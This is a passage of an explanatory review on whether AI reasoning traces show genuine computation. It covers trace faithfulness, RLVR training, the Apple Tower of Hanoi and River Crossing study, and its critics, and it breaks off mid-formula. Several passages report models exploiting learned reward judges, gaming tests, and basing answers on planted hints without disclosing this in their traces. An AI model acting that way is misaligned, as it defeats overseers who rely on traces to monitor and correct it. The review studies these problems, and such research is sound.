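# Do the reasoning traces of AI models show real computation? Evidence from puzzles, thinking-token counts and pass@k

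## Reasoning models, puzzles and three questions about a trace

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long intermediate text, called a trace, before it answers. Language models read and write in word pieces called tokens, and those in a trace are called thinking tokens. A hard problem can take tens of thousands of them. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, in 2024, and most leading models now work this way. A typical trace looks like a person's scratch work. The model restates the problem, tries an approach, breaks off with a "wait", and starts again.

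Many readers therefore take the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes a model that "works through the problem in its own words before answering" and then draws on that work. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this reading has little evidence behind it and gives users false confidence. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that safety researchers read traces to find out whether a model is gaming its tests. That method works only if the text is reliably related to what the model computed. Researchers can test this relation with puzzles such as BlocksWorld and Tower of Hanoi, because a program can check every move.

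### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and puts out one more. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a loop. Let $S_0$ be the user's prompt and $M$ the model. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". The model reads the prompt and adds a token, reads the prompt plus that token and adds another, and so on until the answer is complete. Nothing else passes from one round to the next. (Real systems cache some intermediate results to save time, but the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.)

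The model generates the answer in the same loop as the trace. Traces "really are just text", as the programmer Armin Ronacher put it in August 2026. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a format in which one special marker opens the reasoning and another opens the final answer, and ordinary software separates the two.

The extra text can help because each pass through the network can do only a limited amount of work. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory goes blank every ten seconds, and in each interval they can add one word to the board. They could still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them after each reset. But the board wouldn't show what they worked out in their head during each interval, and other people might not understand the abbreviations on it.

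Their numerical example makes the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the list in order to continue, but nobody could infer the formula from the list with certainty. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would work just as well, but its output of 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value. So a text can be part of a computation without describing it. Experiments are needed to show whether the traces of actual models are like this.

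### Rewards for the final answer

Nothing in the loop forces a trace to make sense, so its content depends on training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its open reasoning model, describes a form of what is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In training, the first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses to each question. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and rewarded correct results. A second reward went to responses that put the trace and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning itself.

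The training algorithm then scores each response against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct, that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that all 16 follow the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the responses with positive scores more likely, including their traces, and the others less likely. A response with the right answer gets +1.73 even if its trace contains an impossible step. If the reasoning is flawless but the model miscopies the result at the end, the response gets −0.58.

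The method does raise accuracy. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method may well favour sound reasoning too, since sound steps are one good way to reach a right answer. But it doesn't guarantee sound steps, as Kambhampati and colleagues and Puduppully and colleagues both stress.

Two of DeepSeek's rewards did apply to the trace. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for the final R1 model the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. A separate safety reward covered the whole response, including the trace. Neither reward depended on whether one step followed from another. Researchers have also tried process supervision, which rewards individual steps, but Puduppully and colleagues note that the published recipes for R1-Zero and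 for Kimi K1.5, another Chinese model, leave it out. DeepSeek said it avoided using learned judges of steps or outcomes on reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

### Why researchers use puzzles

Checking an ordinary trace is slow and uncertain because it may run for pages in loose English, with false starts that the model later abandons. Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, and their problems may have leaked into the training data. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, noticed that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. This would be expected if the models had already seen some of the 2024 problems, but it is far from proof that they had.

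An experimenter can increase a puzzle's size, written N, one disk or block at a time without changing the rules. The prompt contains all the rules, so a model needs no outside knowledge. A simulator, a program that plays out the proposed moves, can check whether each move is legal and whether the sequence reaches the goal. Shojaee and colleagues told the models to write out the full list of moves for each solution they considered in the trace, so a program could find and test those lists as well as the final answer. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, set the number of towers, their height and the number of blocks in the goal separately, and ran the models' plans through a standard validator.

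Puzzles also have drawbacks. They cover only a narrow range of reasoning, as the Apple researchers concede, and exact step-by-step checks may be impossible in less structured domains. Puzzles can also leak into training data. BlocksWorld is a classic test in planning research, so models have very likely been trained on examples of it, which is one reason some experiments rename its actions.

### A four-block example

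In BlocksWorld, lettered blocks stand in stacks, and the task is to rearrange them into a given configuration. Only the top block of a stack can move, and it can go onto another stack or into an empty position. The Apple study's four-block instance starts with A under B on stack 0, C under D on stack 1, and nothing on stack 2. The goal is a single tower on stack 0 with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. The table lists each stack from bottom to top, and these eight moves solve the puzzle:

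| Move | Stack 0 | Stack 1 | Stack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B | C, D | empty |
| 1. B from 0 to 2 | A | C, D | B |
| 2. A from 0 to 2 | empty | C, D | B, A |
| 3. D from 1 to 0 | D | C | B, A |
| 4. A from 2 to 1 | D | C, A | B |
| 5. B from 2 to 0 | D, B | C, A | empty |
| 6. A from 1 to 2 | D, B | C | A |
| 7. C from 1 to 0 | D, B, C | empty | A |
| 8. A from 2 to 0 | D, B, C, A | empty | empty |

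Before each move, the simulator checks that the stack numbers exist, that the source stack has a block on it, and that the named block is on top. After the last move, it compares the stacks with the goal. It does not measure the plan's length, so this plan passes even though putting B on top of D at the start would save a move.

If move 4 instead takes A from stack 2 to stack 0, the move is legal and leaves D and A on stack 0, C on stack 1 and B on stack 2. Move 5 is also legal and puts B on top of A. Move 6 is then supposed to take A from stack 1, but the only block there is C, so the simulator rejects the move. It records the first failure at move 6, although the plan went wrong at move 4. Some errors break no rules. If only move 8 is changed, so that it puts A on stack 1, all eight moves are legal, and the simulator finds the error only when it compares the final stacks with the goal.

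### Valid, useful and faithful

Whether a trace shows "genuine computation" is three questions, and their answers can differ for the same trace. A trace is valid if every step obeys the rules and the steps lead to the stated answer. It is useful if it makes a correct answer more likely. It is faithful if it accurately describes the internal process that produced the answer.

Suppose someone has accidentally left the eight-move solution in the prompt. The model copies it into its answer, and would have done so without writing a trace. It still writes one that works through the eight moves in order, with every state correct and no mention of the leaked solution. The trace is valid, but it did not help the model reach the answer, and it misrepresents where the answer came from.

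Or suppose that a model numbers the stacks 1 to 3 in its trace and converts back to 0 to 2 in its answer, like the program that adds 10 to its Catalan numbers. A simulator that read the trace literally would reject the first move, because the puzzle has no stack 3. A reader who trusted the numbers would misunderstand what the model was doing. The trace would still be useful if the model solved the puzzle more often with this text than without it.

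A trace can also be faithful without being correct or changing the outcome. For example, the model's internal process might lose track of D and treat C as the top block of stack 1. The trace would accurately record that the model is moving C, but the move is illegal, so the plan would fail. The model would have failed without the trace too.

These cases are invented, and in practice the properties may usually go together, but they need different tests. A simulator can determine whether a trace is valid. To measure usefulness, experimenters remove or alter the trace and compare accuracy. Faithfulness is the hardest to test because nobody observes the underlying process directly. One method is to plant a hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently based their answers on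 such a hint without mentioning it in the trace. The review also cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. But it cites other evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the problem right, so results from easy problems may not apply to hard ones.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a more general criterion. In faithful reasoning, all the relevant information in the prompt (P) reaches the answer (A) through the trace (C), so the path is P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, information can also bypass the trace, along the path P → A. The criterion catches the leaked solution. It would miss the renumbered stacks, where all the information can pass through the trace and someone who reads it literally is still misled, so it seems best to treat the criterion as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful trace.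 *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence of reasoning test whether they represent the model's decision process, and it treats validity as a separate matter.

A fourth question is whether the model tracks the puzzle internally, which cannot be answered by reading the trace. As it processes each token, the network computes a large set of numbers, its activations, which might encode the position of every block even when the written trace is garbled. For this reason, Puduppully and colleagues warn that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. A model could also write legal moves without internally representing where the blocks are. Researchers need access to the activations to check either possibility. Shojaee and colleagues could use the closed models in their study only through the companies' interfaces,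 which they list as a limitation.

### Raw traces and summaries

For many leading models, outsiders cannot read the trace either. Anthropic's guide, as of November 2026, states that no setting returns the raw text, which the company says is to prevent misuse. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models return it only on request. OpenAI also offers a summary and withholds the raw tokens, according to its June 2026 guide, *Reasoning models*. Google's *Gemini thinking*, from the same month, describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, shows its full trace.

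The tests above are unreliable on summaries because the summarizer may have introduced an illegal move or corrected one. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues limit their argument to unfiltered tokens and treat summaries as after-the-fact explanations. The Apple researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 for most of their experiments because they could access the traces, which OpenAI's o-series did not allow. Step-by-step checks therefore tend to cover open models and older ones, and their results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

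Outsiders can still measure two things when the reasoning text is hidden. One is the number of thinking tokens, which many researchers treat as a measure of effort. OpenAI and Google report the exact number for each response. The other is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct.

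## Accuracy as four puzzles grow: the Apple study of 2025

*The Illusion of Thinking* is the best-known test of how large a puzzle must be before a reasoning model stops solving it. Shojaee and colleagues posted the paper in June 2025, revised it in November and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They gave reasoning models four puzzles, made each puzzle larger step by step, and counted how many final answers were completely right. For each model and puzzle, accuracy was close to zero beyond a certain size.

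### How the puzzles grow

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other N − 1 disks to the middle peg. Then the largest disk can move across, and the N − 1 disks have to move again to end up on top of it. If $T(N)$ is the smallest possible number of moves, then

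$$T(N) = 2\,T(N-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1$$

which works out to $T(N) = 2^N - 1$. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length: 31 moves for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

Checker Jumping uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and a gap in the middle. The aim is to swap the two groups. Red checkers only move right and blue ones only move left. A checker can slide into the gap, or jump into it over one checker of the other colour.

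The solution takes $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves. Each checker travels N + 1 squares, so together they cover 2N(N + 1). Each red checker must jump or be jumped by each blue one, so there are N² jumps, which cover 2N² squares. Slides cover the remaining 2N squares one at a time, so the total is N² + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)² − 1. With 10 checkers of each colour, the solution takes 120 moves, far fewer than Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks. But checkers can't move backward, so a player can't undo a mistake. With two checkers on each side, sliding both red ones forward at the start jams the board.

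In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat can't cross empty. It holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more. Two pairs need 5 crossings and three pairs need 11, and the number of crossings grows roughly linearly with N.

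BlocksWorld follows the pattern of the four-block example above. Half the blocks start in one stack and half in another, and the goal is a single tower that alternates between them. The player moves all but the bottom block of the first stack onto the second stack, moves the bottom block to the empty third position, and then puts the others back on top of it in their original order. The player then builds the tower in the first position by taking blocks from the two stacks in turn. This method takes 2N − 1 moves for N blocks, so thirty blocks need at most 59.

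### Models, samples and grading

Shojaee and colleagues mostly used matched pairs to compare models with and without thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its trace switched on or off. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 has had the reasoning training described earlier. The Claude pair is the cleaner test of whether a trace helps, since the DeepSeek models also differ in their training. Even the models "without thinking" could do some work step by step, because the answer is a list of moves and a model can read the moves it has already written. The comparison therefore measures how much the extra text before that list helps.

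They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium and high settings, and a smaller open model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, but measured only final accuracy for these. The revised paper adds another matched pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

The Apple researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response. The simulator failed any final answer that contained even one wrong move.

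Twenty-five samples give a fairly rough estimate of accuracy. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten will fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time, so a model that scores zero may still be able to solve the puzzle occasionally. In Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, at least, the samples are also repeated attempts at the same problem, because each size has only one starting position. These limits matter little for a drop from near-perfect accuracy to zero, but small differences between models shouldn't be taken seriously.

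### Three ranges of size

On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. One trace printed in the paper suggests where the extra tokens went. Claude finds the three moves for a two-disk Tower of Hanoi straight away, then goes over them another six times, partly because of a suspected typo in the question.

On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models were more accurate, and their lead widened as the puzzles grew. On large puzzles both kinds of model failed, although the reasoning models kept working up to a somewhat larger size. Shojaee and colleagues found the same three ranges when they gave both kinds of model the same token budget and several attempts.

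The sizes at which this happened varied enormously from puzzle to puzzle:

| Puzzle | N | Moves needed | Model (with thinking) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly always right |
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 | 127 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | under 80% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 | 255 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost never right |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 | 255 | DeepSeek-R1 | 18.2% |
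| Tower of Hanoi | 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 | collapse |
| River Crossing | 3 | 11 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | fails |
| BlocksWorld | 4 | 7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 44.1% |
| BlocksWorld | 30 | at most 59 | DeepSeek-R1 | collapse |

The Claude figures for seven and eight disks come from *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read them off the paper's chart. He adds that o3-mini at its high setting did no better.

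Accuracy drops too steeply between seven and eight disks for a constant error rate per move to explain it. One wrong move spoils the answer, and going from 127 moves to 255 doubles the number of chances to make one. With a constant error rate, the accuracy at eight disks should therefore be about the square of the accuracy at seven. If Claude got 75% at seven disks, it should have got about 56% at eight, but it got almost none right. Something else must have changed in how the model handled the larger puzzle.

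The reason accuracy fell as the puzzles grew is disputed. Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out very long answers. The revised Apple paper includes a response to its critics. Another objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three.

That objection doesn't apply to the result for three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Claude typically broke a rule by about the fourth. The paper also includes a failed answer for two pairs. In it, the third crossing leaves an actor on the far bank with the other actor's agent, while the actor's own agent is still on the near side, yet Claude declares the solution correct. The prompt had illustrated the answer format with a valid solution for two actors and two agents, which Claude could have copied.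 This is a single response chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures occurred.

Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, but solution length was a poor predictor of accuracy across different puzzles. The reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi instances that take around 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping instances that take around ten.

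Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web, so models had seen few examples in training. They add that there are far fewer possible 11-move River Crossing plans than 255-move Tower of Hanoi plans, so the difficulty of the search can't explain the difference. But Lawrence Chan points out in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* that Tower of Hanoi requires no search if you know the recipe. He also notes that solutions to River Crossing with three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, under the puzzle's older names. A model may still fail to connect those versions with one about actors and agents. Training exposure could well matter, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't measure it.

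### Random choices in long answers

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it has computed. A long answer involves thousands of these draws, and one unlucky draw could ruin it. To test whether unlucky draws caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at "temperature zero", where the model always takes the most probable token.

The collapse didn't go away. In Tower of Hanoi it came at eight disks, where ordinary sampling had given 18.2%, instead of at nine. In BlocksWorld it came at four blocks, where ordinary sampling had given 44.1%, instead of at 30. (Neither percentage is a possible share of exactly 25 samples, so the number of scored responses must have been different in this comparison.)

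The authors conclude that random sampling isn't the main cause, and that failure occurs at roughly the same points without it. The first conclusion seems right, but the second holds only for Tower of Hanoi. In BlocksWorld, failure occurred at 30 blocks with sampling and at four without it. The apparent collapse at four blocks may also amount to one wrong answer, because a model at temperature zero gives essentially the same response every time and the study used one fixed layout for each number of blocks.

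In BlocksWorld, R1 failed more often than it succeeded with four blocks, even though that puzzle takes only seven moves. Its accuracy didn't reach its lowest level until 30 blocks, a longer decline than the sudden drop in Tower of Hanoi.

### Giving the models the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues singled out two results as especially surprising. In the first, they added a solution method to the prompt and told the model that it could use the method as a scratchpad. For Tower of Hanoi the method was the recursion behind the $2^N - 1$ formula, written as a short program:

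1. If there is only one disk, move it to the target peg.
2. Otherwise, use this same procedure to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg.
3. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
4. Use the procedure again to move the N − 1 disks from the spare peg to the target.

The researchers expected the models to do better when given the algorithm. Finding a solution should take much more computation than following one, since a solver has to search for moves and check them. But accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same number of disks. The revised paper reports the same outcome for Checker Jumping. The researchers infer that the models fail partly because they don't carry out steps consistently, and not only because they have trouble finding a strategy.

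Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, put more weight on this test than on the collapse itself. In a message that Marcus quotes, Mirzadeh argues that models fail even when they only have to follow the steps, which suggests that "their process is not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh denies arguing that models are unintelligent because they have limits that humans lack.

For Tower of Hanoi, the inference about execution is convincing, partly because Claude could already state the method, which also makes the result less surprising. In the two-disk trace mentioned above, it writes out both the formula and the recursive recipe unprompted. A prompt that repeats the recipe therefore adds almost nothing. Claude still has to produce hundreds of moves without an error, and if it was failing at that before, there is no obvious reason the recipe would help.

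The Checker Jumping test is weaker because the program in its prompt describes a brute-force search, not the pattern of slides and jumps that solves the puzzle. The search tries each checker's possible moves and backs up after a dead end. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the test doesn't separate following a strategy from finding one. The model could also easily use more text than it would have without the program. *LEAD* (2026), a study of the same two puzzles, has a better design. Its prompt gives the optimal strategy for each puzzle, and the model has to write the resulting position after every move.

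### Where the first mistake comes

The second surprise was the position of the first failure move, where the simulator rejects a proposed solution. The first failure typically came around move 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. With 12 disks, models sometimes failed before move 50 of 4,095.

Shojaee and colleagues considered this inconsistent with a model that applies one algorithm at every size. Their case is stronger than they made it, because the 12-disk solution begins with the entire 10-disk solution, all 1,023 moves in the same order. Moving 12 disks to the third peg requires first moving 11 to the middle peg, which requires first moving 10 to the third peg. A model that got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12 therefore failed on a move it had got right in the smaller puzzle.

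The eight-disk figure also fits the sudden drop in accuracy. An accuracy of 75% over 127 moves would mean roughly one error per 440 moves. If errors were still that rare at eight disks, most attempts would have reached the end, and failures would have been spread over the whole solution, but they typically came around move 50.

There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison between ten and 12 disks. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports only that models "sometimes" failed earlier on the larger puzzle. It also reports that the point of first failure varied a great deal between attempts, particularly for reasoning models, so some attempts at 12 disks were bound to fail earlier than some at ten. As in the four-block example, a plan may also have gone wrong before the recorded failure. And a model may change its approach when the solution runs to 4,095 moves. When Chan reran part of the experiment,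 Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded to nine or more disks by saying that the full list would be too long, giving the correct algorithm, and then writing an incorrect list without working through it.

Averaged over all sizes, the reasoning models made their first error later in the solution than their non-thinking counterparts in every puzzle. But on puzzles where both kinds of model had collapsed, such as Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, the model without thinking sometimes made its first error later. "The Illusion of Thinking" takes this as evidence that the failures are not simply due to a shortage of tokens or computation. The result at least shows that a longer trace doesn't guarantee a longer run of legal moves.

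### What the authors concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers. Two further findings contributed to this view. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, models began to write fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The solutions Claude tried in its traces also showed much the same three ranges as its final answers.

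The Apple researchers were more careful about what the puzzles can represent. They concede that the puzzles are narrow and that they couldn't look inside the closed models. They also say that nobody can predict a model's performance from a problem's complexity without considering what the model saw in training, so they use size to compare results only within each puzzle.

The experiments show that these models could not reliably write out long, exact solutions and did not behave like a program running one fixed procedure. Calling these limits "fundamental" is a stronger claim, about what the method can ever achieve, and the evidence comes from a handful of models released within a few months of each other.

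The models in the Apple study came out in early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in January and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Soon after the paper appeared, reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) recounts. Progress in mathematics doesn't establish how a model handles a long list of disk moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and includes the somewhat newer Kimi K2 Thinking alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still describes a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi. The thresholds in the Apple study, such as eight disks for Claude and 30 blocks for R1, are specific to the models tested.

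## Did the models fail to reason or fail to write out the moves?

A model can fail Tower of Hanoi with eight disks because it has no workable method, or because it has one but makes a mistake during the 255 moves. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They believe Shojaee and colleagues at Apple mistook poor execution for poor reasoning, since the models followed a correct plan for many moves before making an error. Other critics had raised related objections in June 2025, soon after the Apple study appeared, and Shojaee and colleagues answer several of them in an appendix to the revised paper.

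### The length of the answer

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the puzzles mostly tested how much text a model could put out. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One move takes about 10 tokens in the required format, so the full list for N disks takes about

$$L(N) \approx 10\,(2^N - 1)$$

tokens. That is 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 10,230 for ten and 40,950 for 12. Thirteen disks would need 81,910, but the Claude and DeepSeek models had only 64,000 for the trace and the answer together. Lawsen puts the ceiling at 12 to 13 disks. In practice it may have been lower, because the prompt told the models to write out in full every solution they considered in the trace. A model that wrote the 12-disk list once in its trace and again in its answer would have run out of room.

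Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes above 12 from the revised paper, but accuracy had collapsed well below that size. Claude's collapsed at eight disks, where the list of moves takes up about 4% of the token budget. Lawsen originally calculated that the budget limited models to six or seven disks, close to where accuracy fell, but the calculation assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that most models' accuracy collapsed well below the new limit.

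The corrected comment instead attributes the gap to models stopping early because the answer would be long. A Twitter user who repeated the Hanoi test had found a model stopping "to avoid making this too long". This does happen, and in Chan's rerun, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers began to describe the list as too long at nine disks. But in the Apple study, the model was already failing almost every time at eight.

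Apple's researchers reply that the first wrong move comes far too early to be explained by a lack of space. With eight disks, they put it at around move 40 of 255 (elsewhere in the paper they say 50). A list that stopped short would still be legal up to that point, but these lists contained wrong moves. The reply doesn't rule out the possibility that a model facing a long task might skip the careful working and write the list carelessly, as Claude did in Chan's rerun.

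### Asking for a few moves at a time

If long answers are the problem, a model should do better when it has to give only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave it puzzles with three to ten disks and asked for a fixed number of moves per request, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Over 10 trials per setting, the model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

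They also had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared memory. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but moved in loops without getting closer to the goal.

With only ten trials, a model that succeeds one time in five would fail all of them about 11% of the time. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that output length alone caused the failures at eight disks.

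It doesn't separate planning from execution, though. The prompts were close to Apple's, which give the rules but no method. A model that starts in the middle of a puzzle has to work out from the position alone which part of the recursion comes next, while a model that writes the whole list can continue its own pattern. So the shorter requests may have made the planning harder. The pairs that went in circles also look more like solvers without a plan than solvers who made mistakes while following one.

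### River Crossing with and without a solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study marked models wrong for failing to find one. Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognizing that a puzzle was impossible, but gives no example of a model recognizing this. Shojaee and colleagues now report results only for puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that their main finding still holds, because most models already failed at three pairs.

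Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable settings, again with 10 trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The 100-pair puzzle requires no search when the boat has four seats. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip moves one pair over and every actor stays with their own agent. Repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings. With five pairs and three seats, no such routine works and few sequences of moves succeed. The result therefore shows that a reasoning model could write out nearly 200 correct moves when the pattern was simple, which is evidence against a general limit on the length of solutions.

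Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the River Crossing failures in the Apple study to unsolvable puzzles. That can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, which has a solution. Gemini had little difficulty with puzzles that, like this one, use a two-seat boat, so the difference between the models seems a better explanation.

Lawsen found a smaller flaw in BlocksWorld. The original prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Finding some plan is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning there is no known fast method that works in general. A model that followed the instruction was therefore attempting a harder problem than the one it would be graded on. The prompt in the revised paper omits the word "minimum".

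### Programs instead of moves

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. That solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens to write out, but the models needed fewer than 5,000 for the program. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving a number, and admits in a footnote that the budget didn't cover enough trials for a proper statistical test.

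The result is easy to believe, because the recursive program is a standard exercise. Shojaee and colleagues say they excluded tools for this reason. They argue that models have probably seen such programs in training, so writing one shows little about whether a model can understand a problem and carry out the steps. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become valuable when nobody has the code yet and the model has to work it out.

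Ruling out tools makes sense in a study of traces, because if a program generates the moves, the trace need not contain them and a simulator may have nothing to check. The paper's other arguments are weaker. One uses the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man produces fluent Chinese by following a rulebook perfectly but understands none of it. It is meant to show that perfect execution isn't understanding. By the same reasoning, a model that listed all 255 moves without a mistake wouldn't have shown that it understood the puzzle.

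They also ask how anyone could expect a model that can't reliably carry out steps to write complex code. Lawsen's test is a small counterexample, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a working program for 15 disks but almost never listed the moves correctly for eight.

The programmer Simon Willison is less interested in this dispute than in whether the models are useful. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he writes that reasoning models solve many problems that earlier ones couldn't, especially when combined with tools, and that they help him whether or not they can do Tower of Hanoi. Usefulness is a sensible test for someone choosing software, but it doesn't help determine what a trace records.

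### Do small errors add up?

Perhaps the models have the right method and simply make a slip now and then. Suppose every move goes wrong with the same small probability ε, whatever happened before. The chance of getting n moves right is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Lawsen illustrates this with tokens. If each token is right 99.99% of the time, an answer of 10,000 tokens, about the length of the ten-disk list, is perfect 37% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it is perfect less than 0.005% of the time. (Lawsen is criticizing this line of argument, on the grounds that it assumes models can't recognize their limits and adapt.)

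The Apple results are a good test of the idea. With eight disks, the first failure came at around move 40, which suggests an error rate of 1 in 40 per move. At that rate, the chance of completing the 31 moves for five disks would be $0.975^{31}$, or about 46%, but Claude's accuracy on five disks was nearly perfect.

If "nearly perfect" accuracy at five disks means 95%, the error rate is about 1 in 600 moves, and at that rate accuracy at eight disks should be about 66%. Even if Claude's true accuracy at five disks was only 89%, about the lowest compatible with 25 correct answers out of 25, it should have solved eight disks 38% of the time. It solved almost none, so its error rate per move must have been many times higher for the larger puzzle.

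Claude usually completed all 127 moves with seven disks, but with eight it typically failed within the first 50. Moves getting harder as the list gets longer can't fully explain this, because the larger puzzle affected even the early moves. Claude may have used a different method, or written a longer or more confused trace before it began the list. We can't tell from accuracy figures which explanation is right, and none of them would settle whether the model was reasoning.

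The sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because a small constant error rate per move would also cause one. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves. With one error per 1,000 moves, accuracy would be 77% at eight disks, 36% at ten and 2% at 12. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* starts from the hypothesis that accuracy would decline gradually if models reasoned algorithmically, and abruptly if they matched patterns. But it also gives the formula behind these figures and notes that the formula leads to a sharp collapse.

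Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a version of the small-errors explanation in which the errors aren't independent. At each step of a repetitive task, a model should draw on only a few of the earlier tokens. In their account it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, and because the same slightly wrong parameters apply at every step, these errors can reinforce one another as the task gets longer. Small errors do no harm at first, because the model has to output some definite token and the right one is still the closest match. Once the error crosses a threshold, a wrong token comes out. With some further assumptions, the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ is

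$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

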